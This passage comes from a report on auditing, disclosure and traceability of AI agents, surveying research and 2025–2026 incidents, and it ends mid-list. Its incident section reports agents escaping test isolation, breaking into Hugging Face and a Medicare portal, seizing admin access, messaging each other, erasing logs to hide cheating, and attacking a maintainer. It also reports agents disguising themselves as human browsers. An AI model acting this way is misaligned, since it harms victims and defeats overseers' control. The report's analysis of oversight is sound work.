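Hagar had 50 runs per condition for each model. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 6% to 20% takes 87 runs per condition, which may be why the increase for Fable 5.1 was not statistically significant. However, Hagar compared answers matched by question and article order, which can reduce the number of runs needed.

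The hiring agent would be much harder to audit. If it hired 10% of one group and 8% of another, auditors would need about 3,200 applications from each group to detect the difference. A company with its own copy of the agent could run them in a test environment. Outsiders would have to send 6,400 false applications to one employer, which would probably notice them.

### Testing situations that the logs leave out

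Extra runs help only if they cover the situations that matter. When a company replaces an agent, its existing logs show what the old agent encountered. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) use the term *audit blind spots* for situations that the new agent will often meet but the logs rarely contain. They propose testing these situations with a limited number of targeted trials, called *probes*.

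Auditors can partly correct for the gaps by reweighting. If refunds will make up ten times as large a share of the new agent's work as they do of the log, each logged refund can count ten times. But when the log contains only a few refunds, one odd case can distort the estimate, and when it contains none, reweighting cannot help. Li and colleagues measure the mismatch by taking each situation's share of the new agent's work, squaring it, dividing by the situation's share of the data, and adding up the results. A perfect match scores 1. The worst-case error they derive is proportional to this score divided by the amount of data.

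In a simplified example, a new customer-service agent will spend 80% of its time on routine questions and 20% on refunds, while the old logs are 98% routine questions and 2% refunds. The mismatch score is 0.8²/0.98 + 0.2²/0.02, or about 2.65. The company has 900 logged cases and can run 100 probes. If the probes resemble the old logs, the score stays at 2.65. If all 100 concern refunds, refunds make up 11.8% of the data and the score falls to about 1.06. To get an equally low error limit from cases that resemble the old logs, the company would need about 2,500 cases instead of 1,000.

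Testers cannot always place an agent directly in a rare situation. A test car, for example, can reach a dangerous junction only by driving there. The full method therefore plans whole routes and revises the plan after each round of probes. Li and colleagues tried it in a simulated grid, a simulated lunar landing and a driving study based on logs from Waymo, the self-driving car company. The method's estimates were more accurate than those from logs alone or from other ways of choosing probes.

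None of these tests involved a language-model agent. The method assumes the auditor knows how likely the new agent is to take each possible action in each situation. Outsiders seldom have that information, and an agent that can write any email has too many possible actions to list. The method also estimates average performance, so an agent could score well while treating a small group badly. Auditors can still use the basic idea of testing most where the logs have the least data.

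### Who carries out the audit

An audit's credibility also depends on who performs it. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (FAccT 2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose that outsiders do work much like that of the internal auditors in 2020. They call this work *assurance*, a term from accounting. In their usage, an audit mainly looks for faults in a finished system, while assurance also examines how people built the system, can begin during development and aims to improve it.

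The prototype has four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for each of those people, a rubric of good practice, and a report template. The researchers applied it to a company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about the prototype. They found early evidence that the process was usable and could identify problems specific to each system. They did not try to show that better procedures lead to better outcomes.

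The framework covers AI systems in general and would be hard to apply to agents. If the accounting firm in the earlier example hired an assurance team, the team could interview the firm's own staff. But the people who allowed permanent deletion work for the harness company, which would have no duty to answer the team's questions.

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that independence comes in degrees. Their protocol scores each audit from 0 to 3 on three scales:

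- *Principal*: who controls and pays the auditor.
- *Substrate*: how far an AI auditor shares its model, tools and hosting with the agent it audits.
- *Evidence*: who could have altered the records without detection.

The lowest score becomes the audit's grade. Before assigning it, auditors list every agent and its permissions, trace who pays and instructs whom, compare the models and tools, and check the origin of each important record. They also test the agent's behaviour. If a company will not disclose which models are involved, the substrate score cannot exceed 1. A named person, not an AI system, must sign the final opinion.

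The substrate scale matters because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* auditors have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the auditors are equivalent to *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

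They apply the grades to an invented agent that checks invoices, and calculate how often an audit would find and report a fault that the agent had missed:

| Audit | Principal | Substrate | Evidence | Grade | Missed faults reported, averaged over four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports on itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| An internal team uses the same model family and the provider's logs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3% |
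| An external firm uses the same model family and tamper-evident logs | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 29% |
| An external firm uses a different model, fixed rules and records from secure hardware | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 84% |
| An auditor appointed by a regulator uses the same methods as that firm | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 93% |

The percentages follow from numbers the authors chose. They assumed, for instance, that when an auditor comes from the same model family as the agent, 90% of its misses have a cause the two share. The table therefore illustrates their reasoning but is not evidence about real audits.

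The calculation also shows a drawback of the lowest-score rule. An external firm that uses the agent's own model family gets the same grade as an agent that reports on itself, although the firm does much better in the calculation. Readers should therefore look at all three scores, which the protocol requires auditors to publish.

### AI tools that help to audit

Auditors increasingly use AI because people cannot test agents fast enough. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses language models to operate test accounts. Each account has a persona with an age, gender, location, race, education and one of nine political types. Auditors can easily create many varied users this way, but if two personas differ in several ways, auditors cannot tell which difference affected the platform's response. The paper also cites research showing that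 language models tend to caricature political and marginalised groups, so a platform may respond differently to a simulated conservative than to a real one.

*AUDAGENT* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) presents a tool that lets users audit their own agents. Several language models translate the agent's privacy policy into rules and vote on the result, and the tool then checks the agent's data flows against those rules while the agent runs. The checks continue after a model update, unlike a test at release. Zheng, Chen and Hu found that many policies had no explicit safeguard for Social Security numbers, and that agents powered by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek did not refuse to process such numbers through outside tools. AUDAGENT can block these transfers, but it is designed for agents whose control software runs on the user's own device.

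In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) tested how AI help changes an audit. They asked 71 students to find failures in a shopping agent, working for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it. One AI assistant suggested attacks, another flagged possible failures and a third drafted reports. With this help, the average success rate of the students' attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and the average number of attack strategies per student rose from 2.5 to 3.3.

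The students also stopped checking much of the work. They submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without edits. The flagging assistant reported a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, although only 51 attacks counted as successful. When it flagged a failure, students chose the same category as the assistant 96% of the time. Students decided for themselves whether an attack had succeeded, so the higher success rate may partly reflect the assistant's influence on their judgement. The assistants and the shopping agent all ran on versions of Gemini 2.5, and Ghanem and Al-Bander would give this setup a low substrate score.

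Park and colleagues then interviewed four practitioners who evaluate AI in online commerce. The practitioners wanted to repeat a successful attack after a repair, and to know when the attack generator had last been updated and why it suggested the attacks it did. If a later audit finds fewer failures, the agent may have improved, or the auditing tool may have changed. Park and colleagues conclude that auditors should record the version of every auditing agent and evaluate those agents regularly. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that auditors who measure a tool's detection rate should also publish its false-alarm rate, because a tool that flags everything will catch every failure.

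This leaves the question of who should check an AI auditor. Jenkins and colleagues leave open whether people, simpler AI or certified agents should do the auditing. The students' unedited reports suggest that putting a person in charge of an AI auditor is not enough if the person has little reason to disagree with it.

### Harms that audits miss

A paired test can detect a small bias in hiring decisions if auditors run it enough times. It is much worse at detecting harms that develop over months, because a simulated user does not change as a person would. In the earlier example of a recommender that gradually gave a viewer a taste for angry political videos, a test account would show which videos appeared but not how a viewer's tastes changed. Researchers would have to follow real people to measure that change.

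Interactions among agents are also hard to test. TRACE isolates one agent to make its results easy to interpret, so it would miss collusion between sellers' pricing agents. Jenkins and colleagues warn that one misbehaving agent can also set off a chain of failures in others. Ten agents make 45 possible pairs and a thousand make 499,500, so auditors could test only a small sample even if they ignored larger groups.

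Outside researchers studying a closed product can either test it through ordinary accounts, without seeing why it behaves as it does, or run a controlled experiment on an open harness that the company does not use. Few companies report outside tests of their agents, so the public often has neither kind of evidence. A regulator with a legal right of access could run a controlled experiment on the product itself. Ghanem and Al-Bander give their highest principal score only to an auditor with that kind of right.

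## What deployed agents disclose about themselves

Most people who want to know how a deployed agent works have to rely on what its developer publishes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) collects that information for 30 prominent agents. It came out in February 2026 and also appeared in the proceedings of FAccT 2026. It describes the agents as they were on 31 December 2025, so some details are already out of date.

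### How the survey worked

The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to search for important agents, which produced 95 candidates. They compared the list with other directories and consulted two experts on Chinese products. An agent then had to meet four criteria for agency, which draw partly on Chan and colleagues' 2023 characteristics:

- *Autonomy*: it works with little supervision, at least to the point where user and agent share the planning and the work.
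- *Goal complexity*: it can pursue a broad goal without step-by-step instructions, and reliably makes at least three tool calls on its own.
- *Environmental interaction*: it chooses its own tools and can change things on a computer as well as read them.
- *Generality*: it copes with vague instructions and adapts to new tasks.

The product also had to be open to the public, usable without programming skills and suitable for many kinds of work. Finally, it had to be popular or come from a prominent developer, such as a company worth at least $1 billion. These rules exclude agents that companies use only internally and specialised ones like the hiring agent in earlier examples.

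Of the 30 agents, 12 work through a chat window, 5 operate a browser or a whole device, and 13 are enterprise platforms where businesses set up their own agents.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, 1,350 in total, and a second person checked every entry. They used public documents, websites and demonstrations, and ran no tests. "None found" meant that they found no public information, while "None" meant that they confirmed something did not exist. Companies had four weeks, over Christmas and New Year, to correct the drafts. Only 23% replied, and the researchers received substantive comments on four agents.

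### Identification, monitoring and stop controls

The results that matter most for traceability are these:

| Subject | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI | 21 have no documented practice |
| Identifying the product to websites | 7 publish a stable name and address ranges |
| Resembling an ordinary visitor | 6 use a name like Chrome's and a home or local address |
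| Signing requests | 1 does so (ChatGPT Agent) |
| Conduct on the web, such as handling CAPTCHAs | 16 have no clear public statement |
| Showing users what the agent did | 10 provide detailed traces, 6 a summary of its reasoning |
| Showing users how much they have used the agent | 12 provide nothing, or only a notice at the usage limit |
| Stopping the agent | 20 document a way to pause or stop it, and 4 have none although they run autonomously |

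The published name is a *user-agent string*, a short text that a program sends to a website to identify itself. Anyone can copy it, so the address ranges are important because a website can use them to check whether a request really comes from the company named in it. Even this check identifies only the product, not the operator behind a particular request. ChatGPT Agent's signature is harder to fake, but it also identifies only the product.

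The six agents that resemble ordinary visitors were not necessarily designed to do so. An agent that runs in its user's own browser will normally have that user's IP address. Browser Use's marketing, however, promotes getting past anti-bot systems and browsing "like a human".

Enterprise platforms generally leave disclosure to the businesses that use them. A shop that builds a customer-service agent on one of these platforms has to decide whether to tell people they are talking to software, and it may not know that anyone expects this disclosure.

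The figure of 12 for usage monitoring refers to what users can see about their own use, so it does not show that those companies fail to monitor their agents for harm. None of the 45 fields covers how long a company keeps its logs.

The four agents without a documented stop control are Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some enterprise platforms, users can only stop all agents at once. It is also unclear from the survey whether the documented stop buttons work. The online shop's owner had a stop button, but her sub-agent kept ordering stock all weekend.

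### Safety testing

The gaps are largest in the eight safety fields, which cover topics such as protective measures, test results and known incidents. Of the 240 entries in these fields, 135 (56%) were empty, compared with 17% of entries across the whole survey. Enterprise platforms had the most gaps (66%), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat agents (44%). Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields, while Moonshot AI's agent and Manus each had information in one.

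For 25 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about third-party tests. Companies published capability benchmarks somewhat more often, for nine agents. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, a page on the project's website, identifies 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Only four of them had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

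Half of the agents come from developers with a general safety framework, but a framework describes a company's intentions and is weak evidence about a particular product. Security certificates are also common, and mostly concern how a company protects data. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tried to break into Breeze, but gives neither the method nor the results.

An agent with an empty field may still have been tested, since a company may keep its results private and the researchers read documents only in English and Mandarin. The counts also depend on judgement. Staufer and colleagues report in one place that two agents have their own *system card*, a document describing a system and its safety tests, and elsewhere that four do. The entry for Claude Code, one of the four, cites a section on misuse in the card for the underlying model, Opus 4.5, which may explain the difference. Some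 totals have also changed. A University of Cambridge press release from February 2026, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gave 198 empty fields and five agents with known security problems, while the current paper gives 227 and eight. These problems do not affect the main result, since most agents would still lack published safety tests if a few entries were reclassified.

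### Why split control makes agents hard to evaluate

Few developers control every part of their agent. OpenAI built both the model and the harness of ChatGPT Agent and runs it on its own virtual computers, so it can test nearly the whole system. HubSpot wrote the harness for Breeze, which runs on OpenAI's models, and each customer fills in a template that determines what the agent does and what data triggers it. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and its customers have no way to inspect the model. Neither OpenAI nor HubSpot controls the outside tools that an agent may call.

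A test of the model alone can therefore miss how the deployed agent behaves. A model might refuse a chat request to delete customer records but delete them when a HubSpot customer's template describes deletion as routine tidying. The test would have to include the template, the tools and the permissions, which OpenAI never sees. HubSpot could test some typical templates, but its customers can write others. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval.

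Nine of the 13 enterprise platforms also let customers choose the model. If a platform offered three models and ten tools that customers could switch on or off, it would have 3 × 2¹⁰, or 3,072, possible configurations, not counting differences in instructions. No developer will test them all. A buyer who sees good results for the model may assume that somebody has tested the agent.

Apart from the Chinese products, nearly all the agents depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. This helps evaluators a little, because they can learn something about many agents by studying a few models, but it also creates the shared weakness that Chan and colleagues warned of in 2024.

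### Comparison with the first edition

The project's first survey, *The AI Agent Index*, came out in February 2025 and covered systems available at the end of 2024. The headline figures seem to show progress:

| | First edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 67 | 30 |
| Fields per system | 33 | 45 |
| Developers who replied | 36% | 23% |
| Systems with a public safety policy or framework | 13 (19%) | 15 (50%) |
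| Systems with published internal safety results | 5 (7%) | 5 (17%) |
| Systems with published outside tests | 6 (9%) | 3 (10%) |

The share of systems with internal safety results more than doubled, but the number stayed at five because theratio was taken over fewer systems. The first edition included 18 academic projects and many specialised coding agents, whereas the second concentrated on popular products and prominent developers. In the first edition, most of the systems with published safety tests came from a few large companies, so a list with more large companies would show a higher percentage even if no developer had changed its practices. The definitions also changed, and only nine fields kept the same wording. Replies fell because the second edition covered fewer academic groups, which had been the most willing to answer.

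Both editions show that developers published much more about what their agents could do than about safety, and that the largest AI companies published the most about safety. Neither edition can show whether disclosure improved during 2025. To measure that, researchers would have to ask the same questions about the same products over time.

### Agents on real websites in 2026

A company's description of its agent can also differ from what the agent does. Perplexity publishes the names of its bots, but in 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, reported that Perplexity had also used undeclared crawlers to get around blocks. The entry for Claude Code records Anthropic's statement that its bots obey websites' instructions, along with complaints from some site owners that the bots had not always done so.

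In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website and directly observed seven browsing agents as they booked a flight, shopped and replied in a forum. When they switched on Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots, only Manus was unable to continue, probably because it identifies itself and Cloudflare lists it as a known bot. The other six, including ChatGPT Agent, finished their tasks. Manus had one of the worst records in the survey for safety information, so an agent that is easy to identify is not necessarily open about safety.

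Websites can sometimes recognise agents that do not identify themselves. The agents in this experiment made the mouse pointer jump to its target instead of moving it across the screen, and several pasted text instead of typing it. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported running on a Mac while using the Windows shortcut for pasting. A program trained on about 1,000 visits by each agent and 546 by students told them all apart almost perfectly. On a kind of task missing from its training, the program scored as low as 0.63 from behaviour alone, where 1 is perfect, but stayed above 0.93 when it also used browser details.

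In a similar experiment, *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) distinguished six agents from one another, from people and from older crawlers with 100% accuracy on its own test site. Both methods identify the product but not its operator, so they could replace only the weakest kind of agent identifier. Developers could also make their agents move and type more like people. A website that records everyone's typing and mouse movements to find agents also collects data that can identify its human visitors.

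Agents that pass for people also distort measurements of traffic. In June 2026, automated systems made 57.4% of requests for web content, according to Cloudflare data reported by the marketing news site PPC Land. That figure includes search engine crawlers and every other kind of bot. In September, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) described AI agents as the fastest-growing part of automated traffic. Cloudflare sells tools for managing and charging such visitors, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But its figures could well undercount agents, since any it fails to recognise may be counted as people.

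An operator may have a practical reason not to identify an agent. In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from 4,705 popular websites and changed only the name that their program gave. They counted sites that refused a name but accepted the same program when it called itself Chrome:

| Name given | Sites that refused |
|---|---|
| Firefox, an ordinary browser | 0.5% |
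| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude-User, which fetches pages for Claude's users | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT-User, which does the same for ChatGPT | 21.2% |
| A common programming library | 23.1% |

The researchers' requests did not come from Anthropic or OpenAI, so a website could reasonably have treated them as impostors. When Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's real program to request 180 of the pages that had refused their imitation, it retrieved 77%. Websites blocked it on only 2%, and the program itself declined to fetch another 14%. Its requests came from an address range that Anthropic had published, but the survey's entry for Claude Code had recorded that Anthropic published none, which shows how quickly these details can change.

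A few sites let the agent in but showed it different content. One major news publisher gave AI visitors a page containing a bank's sponsored text that did not appear in ordinary browsers. A user who got a strangely favourable answer about that bank could not find the cause by visiting the page, and would need a record of what the agent had received.

Chen and colleagues conclude that honest identification puts large companies at much less of a disadvantage than everyone else. Their own figures suggest a smaller disadvantage for many independent developers, who could use a name of their own instead of OpenAI's. On average, 5.7% of sites refused the unknown bot, but the rate was 32% among sites behind Akamai and 0.9% among those behind its competitor Cloudflare. Lying would still have improved access, since the researchers' program could have avoided 61% of the refusals it met under an AI company's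 name by calling itself Chrome. Signed requests would let small developers prove who they are without owning a range of addresses, though websites could still refuse them.

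## What incident reports show about traceability

Incident reports show whether anyone could work out what an agent had done, and whose it was, after something went wrong, whereas company documents describe how agents are meant to work. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 are useful because the people and companies involved made public statements about them.

### Causes of an agent incident

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, presented at AIES in 2025, Ezell and colleagues drew on systems safety, a field that looks for the causes of an accident in the whole system and not only in the last mistake. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

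- *System factors* come from the way developers built the agent, such as its training data.
- *Contextual factors* come from the situation, such as a malicious instruction hidden on a web page.
- *Cognitive errors* are mistakes in handling information, such as misunderstanding a request.

One accident can involve system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. When the agent booked the flight to Lisbon for the wrong day, the harness may have allowed a non-refundable purchase without confirmation (a system factor), the traveller may have written an ambiguous date (a contextual factor), and the model may have read the month as the day (a cognitive error).

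Ezell and colleagues say that to tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used. With access to the system, investigators can rerun the agent under different conditions. Existing collections of AI incidents rely largely on public information, which seldom includes an operator's instructions or a model's written reasoning.

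This framework helps explain an agent's conduct once somebody has noticed the incident and found the agent. In the four cases, much of the difficulty came in those two earlier steps.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free library for drawing graphs that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), he says that coding agents had brought a surge of poor contributions, so the project required any new code to have a human in the loop who could show that they understood it. In February 2026, an account named MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request as a matter of routine. The agent behind the account then published a blog post attacking him personally. It later apologised, according to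 Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*.

People quickly worked out what kind of software was running the account. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, pointed to the row of crustacean emoji in its profile, a running joke among OpenClaw users. But nothing in the profile led to the operator. Nguyen and colleagues, who found 17 of their 20 conditions of unaccountability in OpenClaw, used this incident as evidence. They observed that the agent had a human-sounding identity, while the person behind it was unidentified.

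The operator later came forward anonymously. According to what appears to be Shambaugh's later post, preserved on Longterm Wiki, the operator described the agent as a social experiment to test whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after it published the attack.

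Shambaugh therefore got an explanation that he could not independently check, from someone he could not question further or hold accountable. The agent's instructions and logs would show whether the operator had asked for the attack, encouraged it indirectly or known nothing about it. If such records existed, the operator had them.

An identifier that only labeled the account as an AI agent would have added nothing, because everyone had already guessed that. A stronger identifier would have needed someone to vouch for it, and an agent that runs on its operator's own machine has no deployer to do so. GitHub, the code-sharing site where the account was registered, could verify who is behind every agent account without publishing the name. That would have helped Shambaugh, but with some disadvantage to the many people who contribute to free software under pseudonyms.

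A canary search might also have worked, since the agent read replies on a public page. Even though the operator used models from several companies, the records of any one company that had logged a reply containing the canary would have led to an account.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had tried to isolate the agents from the internet, but they got around the controls. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to the test. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it did not intend any of this.

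Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, describes in some detail an attacker's movements during an intrusion that the company detected through its own AI-assisted monitoring. The company used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, when this would normally have taken days. Commercial models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran an openly available model on its own computers. By the time of publication, it had concluded that an autonomous agent was responsible and had told the police, but it still did not know which model was behind the agent or who was running it.

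OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity connected with the test. OpenAI's staff investigated and found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. When they told Hugging Face on 20 July, it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI computer and the same storage account. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July.

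Identifying the operator took nine days from the start of the intrusion, even though both companies had extensive logs and capable security staff. Chocron and colleagues accept that ordinary investigations like this one can solve individual cases, but they worry about the number of cases, because each one requires separate organisations to find each other and compare records.

An agent identifier would probably not have shortened the search by much. OpenAI had no reason to give these agents an identifier for outside websites, since the agents were not supposed to reach those sites. The agents also used other people's credentials and sent some traffic through other companies' services, where an identifier could easily have been lost. Identifiers might have been more useful inside OpenAI, where many agents shared one login for an internal service.

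OpenAI had also missed earlier opportunities to intervene. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent gain internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a run of the same test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. Staff took the service offline and applied fixes, and the security tests resumed two days later. The agents had been leaving messages for one another, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant this was. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. In these instances, monitoring produced warnings that staff could trace, but staff did not take them seriously enough.

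Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it could investigate the causes much more thoroughly than anyone could in Shambaugh's case. Its findings fit Ezell and colleagues' framework fairly well. Cheating had increased over the training runs that produced the models, and in at least one case training had rewarded it, which is a system factor. Contextual factors included impossible tasks in the test and messages from other agents that drew some models away from their goal. OpenAI needed the models' written reasoning and training records to identify these causes.

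It also found that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating. These attempts were revealed because the models stated their intent explicitly in their written reasoning. Developers cannot count on future models to do the same, which is a strong argument for storing logs where an agent cannot change them.

OpenAI accepted that its models were responsible, published its own account, and had two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, assess the models' behaviour. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there had been no malicious intent. After OpenAI's announcement, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

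### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent had already broken into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending on 19 June 2026 when it got in and retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

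Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The delay had several parts:

- OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. They found it while reviewing billions of past runs.
- OpenAI waited at least another 29 days before telling Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. On 10 September, it sent an email to an inbox for security tips from the public.
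- Staff at the agency first looked at the email about a day and a half later, during a daily check of the inbox.
- The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

Nobody had to search for the agent's operator, because OpenAI knew the agent was its own and told Services Australia by email. But for 83 days, the agency did not know there was anything to investigate. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

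An identifier on the agent's requests would have made little difference unless somebody at the agency had noticed the requests. The incident came to light through OpenAI's logs, but for weeks nobody had examined them closely enough to find it. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents.

Real-time monitoring might have caught the agent sooner. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested the automatic review system from its commercial products on some of the runs involved, and reported that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI ran this test itself and with hindsight, but the result suggests that the company had a useful safeguard it was not applying to internal tests.

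Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it should have informed those affected "much sooner". OpenAI had already apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable", according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's procedures, which officials had designed for deliberate attacks. Staff were unsure whether the incident was anything new, so they did not consider its wider implications early on.

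### Amazon and Perplexity

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity concerns an agent whose operators were easy to find. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the agent disguised its visits as those of a person using an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer.

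In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction to keep Perplexity's agent out of customers' accounts. She thought Amazon would probably be able to show that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. An appeals court put her order on hold later that month.

Amazon already knew which customer was behind each visit, because Perplexity's agent used the customer's login. It wanted to know when software was acting in the customer's place. An identifier naming only the product would have been enough for that. But Perplexity had a commercial reason not to provide one, since Amazon could use it to block the agent. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, many websites refused visitors that gave the name of an AI company's agent, which suggests that this problem is common.

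The shared login would also matter if a customer said the agent had bought the wrong printer, since only Perplexity's logs or her own could show whether she or the agent had clicked the button.

### The cases compared

| | Shambaugh | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Amazon and Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | The person attacked | Hugging Face's monitoring | OpenAI, when it reviewed old runs | Amazon |
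| Main records and who held them | Public posts; any private logs were with the operator and several model companies | Hugging Face had a log of the attack, OpenAI the logs of its agents | OpenAI had the logs of its agent | Amazon had account activity, Perplexity its agent's activity |
| Time to find the operator | Still anonymous after coming forward | Nine days | No search, but 83 days until OpenAI told the agency | None, since customers had logged in |
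| Who answered | An anonymous person | OpenAI | OpenAI | Perplexity, in court |
| Would an identifier have helped? | Only if it led to a verified person | Perhaps, if it had survived the route the agents took | Very little, since nobody was looking | Yes, if Perplexity had used one |
| Would a log have helped? | Yes, to show what the operator had asked for | Logs helped, once the companies compared them | It did, but late | Yes, to separate the agent's actions from the customer's |

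### Identifying an agent and notifying its victims

Shambaugh and Amazon lacked information about who or what they were dealing with, which an identifier is meant to supply. Services Australia needed somebody to tell it that an intrusion had happened. Hugging Face had an identification problem, but an earlier warning within OpenAI could have prevented the intrusion.

An identifier can help a victim contact the deployer only if the victim has noticed something wrong.

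The important questions for those victims are who must report an incident, to whom and how soon. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that companies currently decide for themselves how, when and what to report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that European law required a report of the Hugging Face incident but may not cover future incidents. The Australian review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with a time limit. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

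The Medicare dates give a rough idea of what a time limit on reporting could achieve. If OpenAI had had to report the incident within three days of recording it, Services Australia would have known by 15 August instead of 10 September, cutting the 83-day delay by 26 days. Most of the remaining delay came before OpenAI recorded the incident. A limit that starts at discovery cannot shorten that period, and it could even discourage a company from looking for incidents. A reporting rule would therefore work better alongside a duty to monitor agents as they run.

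Somebody also has to receive the report. OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and then took more than a week to reach the officials responsible for national coordination. A named contact for AI incidents would cost little money and would have helped more in this case than any identifier.

### Incidents that nobody reports

These cases came to light for unusual reasons. Shambaugh had a blog and a story that other writers wanted to repeat. Hugging Face had a security team that could analyse thousands of events in hours, and Amazon could afford a lawsuit. The Medicare breach emerged because OpenAI went back through its logs after the Hugging Face incident. A small business without such advantages might never find out that an agent had been in its systems, and might have nobody to report it to if it did.

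Case reports therefore cannot show how common such events are. By October 2026, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of security incidents involving its agents. This count is a minimum for one company that was searching hard. It does not give a rate, even though OpenAI had reviewed billions of runs, because a single intrusion can involve many runs and a search can miss other intrusions. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for unauthorised access to the country's government systems and found none, a result that companies cannot report if they have not searched.

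Most of the accounts also come from people with an interest in how others see the incident. OpenAI wrote the most detailed report on its own agents, and the only account of how the MJ Rathbun agent worked comes from its anonymous operator. Hugging Face's log and the emails that the Australian government released let outsiders check parts of OpenAI's account.

The slow harms that Chan and colleagues described in 2023 almost never appear in incident reports. An intrusion has a date, a victim and usually some trace in a log, while the biased hiring agent produces no such event to report. Mandatory reporting would not help, because a company can only report incidents it recognises.

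## What interviews and surveys of practitioners add

People who build and supervise agents can describe everyday problems that never become incidents. Researchers have interviewed or surveyed several groups of them, mostly in software. Their answers support much of the theory about divided responsibility but contain little about slow harms.

### How developers oversee coding agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. The authors work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the developers. Most of the developers had at least seven years of programming experience and used agents every day. They described four kinds of oversight:

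- *A priori control*: before assigning a task, the developer sets the agent's permissions and writes standing instructions, such as a list of things it must never delete.
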